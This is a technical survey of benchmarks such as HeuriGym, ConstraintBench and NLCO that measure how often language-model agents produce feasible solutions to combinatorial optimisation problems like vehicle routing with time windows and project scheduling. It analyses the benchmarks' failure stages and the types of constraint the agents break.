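If timeouts account for much of the invalid output, agents should do better with more time. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a related benchmark, partly tests this by giving programs up to an hour per instance on one processor core. It covers eight well-known problems, including vehicle routing, job-shop scheduling and two kinds of facility location. Each problem has an easy set of instances, which the best existing solvers can now handle, and a hard set, in which many instances have no known optimum.

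Feng and colleagues tested three of the CO-Bench frameworks: FunSearch, ReEvo and Self-Refine. Self-Refine revises the best program so far, as Greedy Refinement does. All three used o4-mini, a model from April 2025, and ran for 64 rounds. Feng and colleagues measured the gap to the best known solution on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, where any feasible solution scores below 100 and an instance without one scores 100. They also marked every result in which a method ran out of time or memory on some instance before finding a feasible solution.

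On 15 of the 16 sets, none of the three agents has such a mark. All three failed on some instances of the remaining set, the hard set of the capacitated p-median problem. That problem is to choose a fixed number of sites as centres and assign every other site to one of them without exceeding any centre's capacity. The average gaps on the set's 12 instances were 77 per cent for FunSearch, 74 for Self-Refine and 71 for ReEvo. Since each failure counts as a gap of 100 per cent, FunSearch can have failed on at most nine instances, and the other two on at most eight. The spread of the gaps suggests the true numbers are close to those limits.

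A specialised heuristic found valid solutions to these instances within the hour, with an average gap of 0.3 per cent. The agents probably struggled with the instances' size. Their development instances had 500 sites, while the hard test instances have between 10,510 and 498,378. A program that stores the distance between every pair of sites needs about 2 megabytes for 500 sites, just under a gigabyte for the smallest hard instance and about 2 terabytes for the largest. Such a program would not run out of memory during development, but others evidently did, since Feng and colleagues report frequent memory failures on this problem while the agents were still revising their code.

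These failures strongly affect the averages. ReEvo had the lowest average gap of the three agents on the hard sets, 19 per cent, and nearly half of that comes from this one problem.

At face value, agents kept to the rules far more consistently here than in CO-Bench. But besides having more time, they used a newer model, and the eight problems are standard ones whose rules appear in textbooks, whereas CO-Bench includes many less familiar ones. A feasible solution can also be a poor one. The minimum dominating set problem asks for the smallest group of points in a network such that every other point has a neighbour in the group. Taking all the points satisfies the rule but is useless. On the hard instances of this problem, FunSearch's programs had an average gap of 95 per cent with no marked failures.

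### Contests and larger industrial problems

*HeuriGym* describes both ALE-Bench and CO-Bench as efforts to raise scores on classic problems. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) says less about validity than CO-Bench does. It collects 40 problems from heuristic contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition company. In one of them, a program chooses a fixed number of delivery requests and plans a tour that reaches each pickup point before its drop-off, with two seconds of computing time per instance.

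For each problem, Imajuku and colleagues record the score, the rank among the human contestants and a "performance" figure, derived from the rank and usually between 0 and 3,500. In the June 2025 tests of up to 22 models without long revision, OpenAI's o3 reached an average performance of 1,044, compared with 1,260 for human contestants. GPT-4o averaged 585 and fell below 400 on a quarter of the problems. A weak heuristic and an invalid output both lower the rank, so these figures don't show how often programs broke the constraints. Agents can generate new test cases and run the official scorer on them, so they can check for bugs that a fixed development set might miss.

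The newest evidence on feasibility comes from *FrontierOR* (May 2026), a benchmark in which models write programs to solve large industrial optimisation problems described in words. The programs are compared with Gurobi models that people have checked. Most of them ran, but they were less likely to produce feasible solutions as the instances grew. The most common failures were wrongly specified constraints and output that did not fit the required format, followed by implementation errors. Wrongly specified constraints were also among the main failures of the CO-Bench agents a year earlier, and crashes were a minor problem in both benchmarks. In a single attempt, the best model scored 39 per cent on a measure that combines solution quality and speed relative to Gurobi.

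## At what stage do the programs fail, and on which constraints?

CO-Bench's valid-solution rate does not distinguish between a crash, a timeout and a broken constraint. *HeuriGym* separates them, so readers can see how far each program got before it failed. A team from Cornell, Harvard and NVIDIA released this benchmark in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The nine models in its results came out in late 2024 and early 2025, so they are from roughly the same generation as the models in CO-Bench.

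To keep the models from solving problems from memory, the team left out famous ones such as the travelling salesman problem, and kept a problem only if its most-cited paper had fewer than 1,000 citations. The nine remaining problems have 218 instances in total and come from chip design, compilers, biology and logistics. The team also showed the descriptions to a weaker language model and asked which details needed clarifying before it wrote code. This makes unclear wording a less likely cause of failure, but doesn't rule it out.

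### Three stages and one score

For each instance, a program can pass up to three stages:

1. **Execution.** The program runs and can read and write files.
2. **Solution generation.** It returns output in the required format within the time limit. The limit is 10 seconds for six of the problems, one minute for two and five minutes for the last.
3. **Verification.** The checker finds that the solution satisfies every constraint.

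The team report the share of instances that pass each stage within one, five and ten rounds. An instance counts if any program from those rounds passed it, so the share can combine the successes of several programs. For example, o4-mini-high (OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting) solved 163 of the 218 instances at some point in ten rounds, but its best-scoring programs, one for each problem, solved only 151.

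The team also combine validity and cost in a single score, the Quality-Yield Index (QYI). Let c be the cost of a valid solution and c* the cost of an expert's solution to the same instance. Then

quality = the average of min(1, c*/c) over the valid solutions

yield = the number of valid solutions / the number of instances

QYI = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield).

Suppose a program returns valid solutions to five out of ten instances, and each costs 25 per cent more than the expert's. Its quality is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and its yield is 0.5. Its QYI is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Its average score on CO-Bench would be only 0.4, because each of the five failures counts as 0. The QYI penalizes failures less, although a program with no valid solutions scores 0 on both measures.

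The best model by this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored 0.62. The team take this to mean that its solutions were about 60 per cent as effective as an expert's, but the example shows that the same score can come from better solutions to only half of the instances. Looking at yield and quality separately is safer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 for yield and 0.67 for quality.

### Where the programs drop out

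The table shows the percentage of the 218 instances that passed each stage. The last column gives the share with a valid solution after only one round.

| Model | Program runs | Well-formed output | Valid solution | Valid after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83.9 | 67.4 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 89.4 | 65.1 | 20.2 |
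| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 97.7 | 60.1 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 87.6 | 46.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 86.2 | 45.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.3 | 84.9 | 35.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5 | 78.4 | 33.9 | 20.6 |

After ten rounds, o4-mini-high had returned well-formed output for every instance, but the checker had rejected all its solutions for 55 of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had returned well-formed output for 213 instances and valid solutions for 131 of those. The checker had rejected all its solutions for the other 82.

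The results for each problem correspond to whole numbers of instances, so they can be added up. Nine models and 218 instances make 1,962 cases, each being one model's work on one instance. The next table groups the cases by the furthest point that any program reached.

| Furthest point reached | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The program did not run | 670 | 33 |
| It ran, but without well-formed output in time | 279 | 193 |
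| Well-formed output, but no valid solution | 509 | 639 |
| Valid solution | 504 | 1,097 |

Ten rounds eliminated nearly all the crashes and more than doubled the number of valid solutions. But the number of cases that failed at the checker rose from 509 to 639. So in at least 130 cases, a program that at first crashed or gave no usable output was later replaced by one that returned well-formed but invalid solutions. Checker failures made up 35 per cent of all failures after one round and 74 per cent after ten.

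### Which problems have the most rejected solutions

The following table adds up the results of all nine models after ten rounds.

| Problem | Cases | Well-formed output | Valid solution | Stuck at the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup and delivery with time windows | 270 | 264 | 44 | 220 |
| Technology mapping | 279 | 277 | 108 | 169 |
| Global routing | 216 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| E-graph extraction | 207 | 207 | 131 | 76 |
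| Protein sequence design | 216 | 214 | 168 | 46 |
| Operator scheduling | 216 | 216 | 197 | 19 |
| Airline crew pairing | 126 | 90 | 79 | 11 |
| Mendelian error detection | 180 | 159 | 150 | 9 |
| Intra-operator parallelism | 252 | 224 | 220 | 4 |

Pickup and delivery and technology mapping together make up 61 per cent of the cases that stopped at the checker. By contrast, programs for intra-operator parallelism sometimes ran out of time, but the solutions they returned were nearly always valid. In this problem, a program chooses how to spread each step of a machine-learning computation over several processors, and the main constraint is a memory limit that must hold at every moment.

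A low number in the last column can also result from failures at an earlier stage. In airline crew pairing, which groups flights into sequences that a crew can legally work, five models solved all 14 instances. Neither Gemini model returned well-formed output for any instance, so the checker had no solutions from them to reject.

Global routing was the only problem that no model solved even once. The task is to plan rough paths for the wires on a chip, connecting the right points without crowding too many wires into one region. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini-high returned well-formed output for all 24 instances, but every solution was invalid. DeepSeek-V3 returned well-formed output for eight instances, Gemini 2.5 Flash for five, and the other four models for none.

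In technology mapping, by contrast, valid solutions are easy to find. The task is to rebuild a logic circuit from lookup tables with at most six inputs each, using as few tables as possible. In its second round, o4-mini-high wrote a program that copied the circuit from the input file to the output file, with one table for each node. *HeuriGym* reports that this passed every test, although it used far too many tables. Yet five of the nine models produced no valid mapping in ten rounds. Since valid solutions are easy to find, the fault must lie in how their programs built the mapping or wrote it out.

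### Pickup and delivery with time windows

In this problem, each request is a load that one van must collect at a pickup point and then take to a drop-off point. A van's total load can never exceed its capacity. Each point has a time window, and a van that arrives early has to wait. The objective is to minimise the total travel cost.

When vans only deliver from a depot, the order of the stops makes no difference to the capacity rule. With pickups, the load rises and falls along the route, so a change of order can overload the van. The order also determines when the van gets to each stop. A program has to update both quantities from one stop to the next:

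load after the next stop = load before it + parcels collected − parcels dropped off

arrival at the next stop = max(arrival here, opening time here) + service time here + driving time.

The max accounts for waiting, and the service time is how long the van spends loading or unloading.

This example is invented, not taken from the benchmark. A van with room for 10 parcels leaves its depot at minute 0. All the stops are on one straight road, and the van spends 5 minutes at each. Request 1 is for 6 parcels and request 2 is for 5.

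| Stop | Drive from depot | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup 1 | 10 minutes | opens at minute 20 |
| Pickup 2 | 20 minutes | closes at minute 55 |
| Drop-off 1 | 30 minutes | none |
| Drop-off 2 | 40 minutes | none |

The van can visit the four stops in six orders that put each pickup before its drop-off. In four of these, it collects both loads before delivering either, so it carries 11 parcels at once. The table shows the other two orders and the shortest of these four, including the drive back to the depot.

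| Order of stops | Driving time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup 1, pickup 2, drop-off 1, drop-off 2 | 80 minutes | 11 parcels on board |
| Pickup 1, drop-off 1, pickup 2, drop-off 2 | 100 minutes | reaches pickup 2 at minute 60, 5 minutes late |
| Pickup 2, drop-off 2, pickup 1, drop-off 1 | 120 minutes | valid |

Delivering the first load before collecting the second solves the capacity problem but makes the van late for pickup 2. The van reaches pickup 1 at minute 10, waits until 20 and leaves at 25. It reaches drop-off 1 at 45, leaves at 50 and gets to pickup 2 at 60. A program that omits either the waiting time or the service times would put that last arrival at minute 50 and accept the route.

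Heuristics make these updates harder because they often improve a route by inserting or moving a stop. A new pickup raises the load at every stop until its drop-off. It also delays later stops until the van reaches a planned wait long enough to absorb the delay. A program that updates only the stops next to the change makes much the same mistake as one that checks only neighbouring aircraft.

As with the aircraft, an easier instance could hide the error. If pickup 2 closed at minute 65, the program that ignores waiting would find the best valid route, at 100 minutes. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in tests of solver code for vehicle routing. A test that checks only the objective value can miss an error in the constraints.

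The benchmark has 30 pickup-and-delivery instances. The table gives the number with a valid solution after one, five and ten rounds.

| Model | Well-formed output, ten rounds | Valid, one round | Valid, five rounds | Valid, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 2 | 27 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| o4-mini-high | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
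| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the nine models got the output format right on every instance, but almost all of them failed on the constraints. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 29 instances, while o4-mini-high, which had the most valid solutions overall, solved one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's count rose from 2 in the first round to 27 in the fifth.

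Such jumps are expected when one program handles all the instances. If the program updates the time incorrectly, most routes will have a late arrival, and a single correction can make most of them valid. The results on the 30 instances are therefore far from independent, so the table is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash handles these constraints better than the other models.

### Four types of error

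The team sorted the most common errors into four types:

- **Hallucinated APIs:** the program calls library functions that do not exist or are out of date.
- **Incorrect algorithmic logic:** the general approach is reasonable, but the program carries it out wrongly.
- **Constraint misunderstanding:** the program ignores or misinterprets a constraint.
- **Timeouts:** the program returns nothing, or runs for too long.

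These types only partly match the three stages. A call to a missing function normally stops a program in the first stage, and a timeout stops it in the second. A solution that fails in the third stage could come from faulty logic or from a misunderstood constraint. If a program ignores waiting time in the delivery example, the agent may have misread the rule, or it may have known the rule and lost the line of code during a revision. The checker would report the same late arrival either way, so the 639 cases stuck at the checker should not all be counted as misunderstandings.

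The worked examples of errors in *HeuriGym* are all crashes. For operator scheduling, Gemini 2.5 Flash imported OR-Tools, which was not among the three outside libraries the instructions allowed. This broke a rule about the working conditions rather than a constraint of the problem. o4-mini called Python's "random" module as if it were a function. Llama 4 Maverick changed a dictionary while looping over it, which Python does not allow. The remaining example is an unmatched bracket.

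Python's error messages for these crashes give the file and the line. A checker's message can identify the broken constraint, but the agent still has to work out which part of a long program caused the violation. This may be one reason ten rounds removed nearly all the crashes but left so many violations.

### Runs with newer models

The benchmark's leaderboard now has 21 models after an update announced in February 2026, and 12 of them are newer than those in the tables above. The newer models had only five rounds, so their results should be compared with the older models' five-round figures, such as 69.7 per cent valid for o4-mini-high, not their ten-round ones.

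Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, reran four of the nine problems with Gemini 3 Flash. They used about 30 instances per problem, half for development and half for testing, and averaged three runs. They compared the original method, in which the model writes the whole program, with their own, in which it writes two parts of a fixed search procedure. One part builds a first solution and the other chooses what to change in it. The table gives the QYI on the test instances.

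| Problem | Whole program | Parts of a fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup and delivery with time windows | 0.000 | 0.808 |
| Technology mapping | 0.210 | 0.713 |
| Intra-operator parallelism | 0.477 | 0.636 |
| Airline crew pairing | 0.603 | 0.918 |

A QYI of 0 means no valid solutions, so the whole programs for pickup and delivery failed on every test instance in all three runs. Yu and colleagues also observed that whole programs often violated constraints. With the same model, the other method reached a QYI of 0.808. Since quality can't exceed 1, that score requires a yield of at least 0.68, or valid solutions to about two thirds of the instances.

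The older Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote whole programs that solved 29 of the 30 pickup-and-delivery instances, so Yu and colleagues go too far in concluding that writing the whole program directly is not enough for problems with complex constraints. The comparison doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the two experiments differ in their instances, in how they split those instances and in the randomness of the model's output.

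Results also vary widely between runs. For technology mapping, the reported average is 0.210 and the standard deviation is 0.364. With three runs, those numbers fit two scores of 0 and one of about 0.63, none of which is close to the average.

### Six kinds of vehicle routing

Pickup and delivery combines several constraints, so it is hard to tell which one causes a failure. The survey *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) offers a partial comparison. It used the HeuriGym loop to have nine models write programs for six kinds of vehicle routing. Each kind had 16 development instances and 64 test instances, all with 50 customers. The models were three from DeepSeek (R1 14B, V4-Flash and V4-Pro), three from Qwen (3.5 9B, 3.6 27B and 3.7-Plus) and three from OpenAI (gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5).

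| Kind of routing | What it adds or changes | Models with a valid result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | – | 9 of 9 |
| Split delivery | several vans may share one customer's order | 9 of 9 |
| Route-length limit | no route may exceed a maximum length | 9 of 9 |
| Open routes | vans need not return to the depot | 9 of 9 |
| Backhauls | vans also collect goods, but only after their deliveries | 8 of 9 |
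| Time windows | vans must serve each customer within a set period | 8 of 9 |

Two small models failed in all ten consecutive attempts to find a valid solution, DeepSeek-R1 14B on problems with time windows and Qwen3.5 9B on problems with backhauls.

Xiu and colleagues attribute the difference to what a program has to track. For capacity alone, it tracks the space left in each van, and a route-length limit adds the distance left. Both are running totals, and swapping two customers on a route doesn't change the total load. With time windows, the program has to update arrival, waiting and service times together at every stop, and the same swap can make the van late for a customer much further along the route.

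Backhauls also restrict the order of stops, because a van can't make any more deliveries on a route after its first collection. A heuristic that always goes to the nearest customer could reach a collection point early and leave the remaining deliveries to other vans. The program also has to track two loads for each van, the goods going out and the goods coming back.

This explanation is plausible and fits the pickup-and-delivery results, but two failures are little evidence for a ranking of constraints. DeepSeek-R1 14B failed with time windows but had a valid result with backhauls, and Qwen3.5 9B did the reverse. Xiu and colleagues list three possible causes without separating them: insufficient understanding of the constraints, incomplete updates and failed execution.

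The counts in the table also don't measure the share of instances solved validly. Xiu and colleagues left infeasible solutions out of the average costs, so a model could have a valid result for a kind of routing and still have failed on some of its 64 instances. The count of 8 out of 9 is therefore not comparable with the 44 valid solutions in 270 cases from the original benchmark, and it doesn't show that newer models can largely handle time windows. The newer test also left out paired pickups and drop-offs.

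The time limits also differed. GPT-5.5's programs had the lowest average cost on all six kinds of routing, but they took 130 to 619 seconds, while most of the others took 2 to 10. The original benchmark allowed 60 seconds for pickup and delivery. Under the route-length limit, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen3.5 9B had the same average cost, 894.84, compared with 667.11 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek and Qwen probably wrote the same simple heuristic, which was enough for a valid result when the program only had to keep running totals.

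## Do models also break constraints when they answer without code?

When a program returns an invalid route, the agent may have misread the rules or made a mistake in the code. A model that answers directly writes no code, so it can't call a missing function, and it only has to solve the instance it is given. If programming errors were the only cause of broken constraints, direct answers would be valid.

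But without code, the model has to search in text. For the three planes in the landing example, it would write down an order, work out the landing times, compare every pair and start again if any pair is too close. The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three planes to 3,628,800 for ten. The model also has to do the arithmetic itself, within its output limit. Even if it interprets the separation rule correctly, it could still lose track of a landing time or reach the limit before it finishes.

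### ConstraintBench

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou et al., 2026) tested how well six models answer directly, without code, in February 2026. It has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten domains. For each task, a language-model agent turned a short brief, such as one about a mid-size electronics retailer in peak season, into a scenario with its own numbers and rules. The solver Gurobi then solved the formal version, and the team kept only tasks for which Gurobi could prove the optimum, so every task has a feasible solution and a known best value.

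Each model received the description and the required output format. It had one attempt, without a solver or feedback, and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A checker tested every constraint separately and recalculated the objective value, because the value in a model's answer is sometimes wrong. Output that the checker couldn't read counted as infeasible.

| Model | Feasible, % of tasks | Feasible and within 0.1% of optimum, % of tasks | Average quality of feasible answers, % of optimum | No usable answer, tasks |
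|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0 | 30.5 | 95.2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0 | 21.0 | 93.8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 12.5 | 94.0 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 50.5 | 8.5 | 89.0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 21.5 | 96.0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5 | 8.5 | 94.8 | 0 |

GPT-5.2-pro gave feasible answers to 130 tasks, only two more than GPT-5.2. Feasible answers averaged 89 to 96 per cent of the optimum, and Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility is the main bottleneck. Those averages cover only the tasks on which a model met every constraint, so they come mostly from the easier domains.

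The next table gives the results by domain. The median gap is the optimality gap of the middle answer among the feasible ones.

| Domain | What the model decides | Feasible, average of six models, % | Feasible, GPT-5.2-pro, % | Median gap, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | which sites to open and whom they serve | 85.0 | 100 | 9.41 |
| Production mix | how many units of each product to make | 83.3 | 95 | 0.03 |
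| Order fulfilment | where to source each ordered product | 79.2 | 70 | 1.16 |
| Job-shop scheduling | when each operation starts, and on which machine | 76.7 | 95 | 1.32 |
| Shift scheduling | who works which shift | 70.8 | 85 | 0.00 |
| Portfolio | how much to invest in each asset | 66.7 | 65 | 1.11 |
| Vehicle routing | the route of each vehicle | 41.7 | 65 | 9.85 |
| Bin packing | which bin each item goes into | 26.7 | 70 | 0.00 |
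| Project planning | when each task starts and finishes | 8.3 | 5 | 4.35 |
| Crew assignment | how many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8 | 0 | 7.04 |

Average feasibility ranges from 85.0 per cent in facility location to 0.8 per cent (one of 120 answers) in crew assignment. Crew assignment and portfolio choice are not strictly combinatorial problems, because they involve continuous quantities.

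Project planning and crew assignment account for 39 of GPT-5.2-pro's 70 infeasible answers. Without these two domains, its feasibility rate would be 81 per cent instead of 65, so the overall rate depends heavily on whether they are fair tests.

The known best values for facility location may also be too low. None of the 102 feasible plans came within 0.8 per cent of Gurobi's optimum, even though GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint on all 20 tasks. The paper's formal model lets several facilities share one customer's demand, while the sample prompt requires exactly one facility per customer. Sharing can be cheaper where capacity is tight, so Gurobi's optimum may be lower than the cost of any plan the prompt allows. This probably doesn't explain all 102 gaps, since sharing saves nothing when every facility has spare capacity.

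### What the violation counts measure

The checker recorded 4,314 violations, which Tso and colleagues group by domain and type. The number of infeasible answers can be calculated from the feasibility rates they report.

| Domain | Most common violation | Violations | Infeasible answers | Violations per infeasible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project planning | duration too short | 1,412 | 110 | 12.8 |
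| Crew assignment | too few hours on a task, unbalanced workloads | 1,346 | 119 | 11.3 |
| Bin packing | a bin that does not exist | 691 | 88 | 7.9 |
| Vehicle routing, portfolio and shift scheduling | missed delivery windows, investment shares, rest rules | 615 | 145 | 4.2 |
| Facility location | budget exceeded | 79 | 18 | 4.4 |
| Order fulfilment | minimum order sizes, conditions on vendors | 26 | 25 | 1.0 |

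The remaining 145 violations fit none of these groups. The averages are slightly too low because the infeasible answers include the 22 that the checker couldn't read.

Project planning has 54 times as many violations as order fulfilment, but only about four times as many infeasible answers. The number of violations depends on how often a rule applies within one task. Misreading durations once can produce a violation for every job in a project, whereas exceeding the total budget produces only one. Project planning and crew assignment make up 64 per cent of the violations but only 41 per cent of the infeasible answers, so the violation counts can't show which kind of mistake makes the most answers infeasible.

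Tso and colleagues describe the facility location and order fulfilment errors as near misses, but that description fits order fulfilment better. Order fulfilment had an average of one violation per answer. The infeasible facility location plans had more than four violations each, so many of them must have had problems besides a budget that was slightly too small.

In vehicle routing, the most common violation was missing a customer's delivery window, which happened 29 times. There were 70 infeasible answers, so at least 41 of them were infeasible for other reasons. The three OpenAI models gave feasible routes for 44 of their 60 tasks, and the other three models for only 6 of 60. This split by company could come from how the models write out a route as well as from how they plan it.

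Crew assignment had 38 types of violation. Tso and colleagues take this variety as a sign that models can't reliably identify the problem's structure. It could equally mean that models interpret the rules correctly but can't find hours that satisfy every rule at once. Each rule is easy to meet separately, but a model that moves hours to fix one task can leave another short or overload a worker.

### Were the durations too short?

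Most of the project planning violations had the same message, that a task's duration was too short. All six models made this error on nearly all the projects. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misread how durations work.

Another explanation is that the models and the checker count periods differently. Suppose a job takes 3 periods and starts in period 1. It occupies periods 1, 2 and 3, so many people would write that it finishes in period 3. A checker might require

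finish − start ≥ duration.

For this job, 3 − 1 is 2, so the checker would report that the duration is too short. If the left side were finish − start + 1, it would accept the same answer. When the checker uses finish − start, a model that counts with the extra 1 gets every job wrong, however good its plan is. In a project of about a dozen jobs, that would produce roughly the 13 violations per answer in the table.

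The job-shop results support this explanation. Operations in those tasks also have durations and must wait for earlier ones to end, yet the same models gave feasible answers to 92 of 120 tasks. The answers list start times and machines but no finish times, so there is no finish period to count differently.

The team's method for building the tasks would not have exposed such a mismatch. The team used Gurobi to prove that each formal problem had a solution, but this doesn't show that the generated text described the same problem. The paper includes a sample prompt only for facility location, so readers can't check the wording on durations.

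However, GPT-5.2 gave feasible answers to 5 of the 20 projects, which would have been very unlikely under a fixed mismatch unless some of the texts were clearer than others. The models may also have cut job durations to shorten the project, which is the objective. Rescoring the same answers with the other formula would show how many of the violations depend on the choice of formula.

A similar doubt applies to bin packing. The paper's example of an invented bin is "b2-1", which Tso and colleagues call a hallucination, but it looks like a name for the first copy of a bin called b2. If the task offered several bins of one type, a model would need some way to tell them apart, and the packing itself could be sound. Software that expects the original names still couldn't use such an answer, but the error would have little to do with capacity.

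### One attempt and a limit on length

Of the 22 answers that the checker couldn't read, 18 were missing because the model used its whole output limit on reasoning before writing a solution. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 13 of the 22. When unreadable answers are excluded, 52.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were feasible, compared with 51.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's, which reverses the order of the two models. Even if all 13 unreadable answers had been feasible, Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached 55.5 per cent, well below the two GPT-5.2 models.

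The models also had no chance to correct their errors. An agent that learned that "b2-1" was not a valid name could probably fix it in the next round. The closest comparison in *HeuriGym* is therefore the result after one round, when the best model had produced valid solutions for 53.2 per cent of instances.

Each domain has 20 tasks, so one task changes the domain's score by 5 percentage points. Tso and colleagues used settings that make a model's output repeatable, and repeating 20 tasks produced identical answers. This rules out random variation between runs, but a small change in wording could still affect the results.

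### NLCO

*Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher feasibility rates. The models again answered without code or a solver. The paper's benchmark, NLCO, covers 43 combinatorial problems with 50 instances in each of three sizes, for a total of 6,450. Most are smaller versions of instances from standard collections. A small travelling salesman instance has 5 to 10 places, a medium one 11 to 15 and a large one 16 to 25, so even the large instances are much smaller than those in CO-Bench.

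The table gives the percentage of feasible answers and of optimal ones. An answer counts as optimal if it is feasible and matches a solver's value, which for some problems is only close to the best possible. "Reasoning" marks a reasoning model or mode.

| Model | Feasible, small | Feasible, medium | Feasible, large | Optimal, small | Optimal, medium | Optimal, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
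| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 98.9 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 98.8 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 91.6 | 76.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 98.7 | 96.7 | 93.2 | 89.0 | 70.4 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 98.7 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 69.1 | 54.1 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 98.9 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 98.3 | 93.6 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 70.9 | 53.4 |
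| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.4 | 86.1 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4 | 58.1 | 48.9 | 38.7 | 17.5 | 7.8 |

For every model in the table, optimality fell by more percentage points than feasibility as the instances grew. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning, feasibility fell 15 points, from 93.4 to 78.5 per cent, and optimality fell 41 points, from 72.1 to 31.1 per cent. The extra infeasible answers explain only part of the drop in optimality, because the optimal share of feasible answers also fell, from 77 to 40 per cent.

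Two of DeepSeek-V3.2's delivery plans show how its search changes with problem size. For nine houses, the model calculated distances and tried three orders for one van, which shortened the route from 314.9 to 313.8 and then to 275.3. For 18 houses, it grouped them by area and chose the order of stops with much less arithmetic. Its four routes carried 84, 73, 77 and 16 units, well under the limit of 150 per van, but the last van made a separate trip for only two houses.

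With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2's feasibility on large instances rose from 78.5 to 92.9 per cent, and its average output grew from about 4,000 to 19,400 tokens. Part of the improvement may come from having enough tokens to finish, because the standard version was limited to 8,192 output tokens while the reasoning version could use its provider's maximum.

### Which constraints cause the failures

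The percentage of feasible answers varies much more between problems than between the best models. The table shows this percentage for selected problems, averaged over all 16 model versions in NLCO.

| Problem | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sets to cover the most elements | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Travelling salesman | 97 | 93 | 91 |
| Vehicle routing with capacity limits | 96 | 94 | 85 |
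| Travelling salesman with time windows | 72 | 46 | 19 |
| Pickup and delivery with time windows | 69 | 49 | 34 |
| One machine, penalties for late jobs | 98 | 94 | 88 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 71 | 48 | 44 |
| Project scheduling with limited resources | 60 | 38 | 31 |
| Bin packing | 98 | 92 | 83 |
| Packing rectangles into a strip | 53 | 33 | 15 |

Adding time windows to the travelling salesman problem cut the share of feasible solutions on large instances from 91 to 19 per cent. A delay early in the tour can make the salesman late at every later stop. Time windows also caused many of the program failures in *HeuriGym*, so models have trouble with them whether or not they write code.

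In single-machine scheduling, late jobs had little effect on feasibility because due dates, like target times in aircraft landing, are part of the objective. On large instances, 88 per cent of solutions were feasible.

Jiang and colleagues sort the problems by the patterns their constraints follow, such as making a tour, staying within a budget or keeping times consistent. Problems that combine two patterns had only slightly lower feasibility than those with one, at 88.1 against 88.8 per cent on small instances and 70.7 against 73.6 per cent on large ones. The kind of constraint evidently matters much more than the number of patterns.

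They also report more failures on bottleneck objectives, which minimise the worst value, such as the finishing time of the last job, rather than a total. When the failure is an infeasible answer, the cause is probably the problem's constraints rather than its objective. The p-median and p-center facility problems both choose a fixed number of sites and assign every customer to one, but p-median minimises the total distance and p-center minimises the longest. On large instances, the models gave feasible answers to 87 per cent of p-median problems and 88 per cent of p-center problems. Most of the other bottleneck problems involve scheduling, and their rules about time and overlap are hard to satisfy whatever the objective.

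Inconsistent timing was the largest cause of infeasible answers in the pooled results, at 31.7 per cent, and another 12.6 per cent ran into token limits. These shares mainly describe the weaker models, because five model versions without extended reasoning produced nearly two thirds of the about 20,000 infeasible answers, while GPT-5.1 produced 163.

The strongest models also gave valid answers far more often than average on instances with time windows. GPT-5.1 gave feasible answers to 97 per cent of the 1,650 routing and network instances, so it failed on fewer than 60. Even if all of those failures were among the 300 instances with time windows, it gave valid answers to at least 80 per cent of the 300, compared with an average of 48 per cent for all models.

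### Why the two benchmarks disagree

o4-mini took both tests at its high reasoning setting. It was feasible on 50.5 per cent of tasks in ConstraintBench but on 92.5 per cent of even the large instances in NLCO. The difference must come from the tasks, their wording or the checkers.

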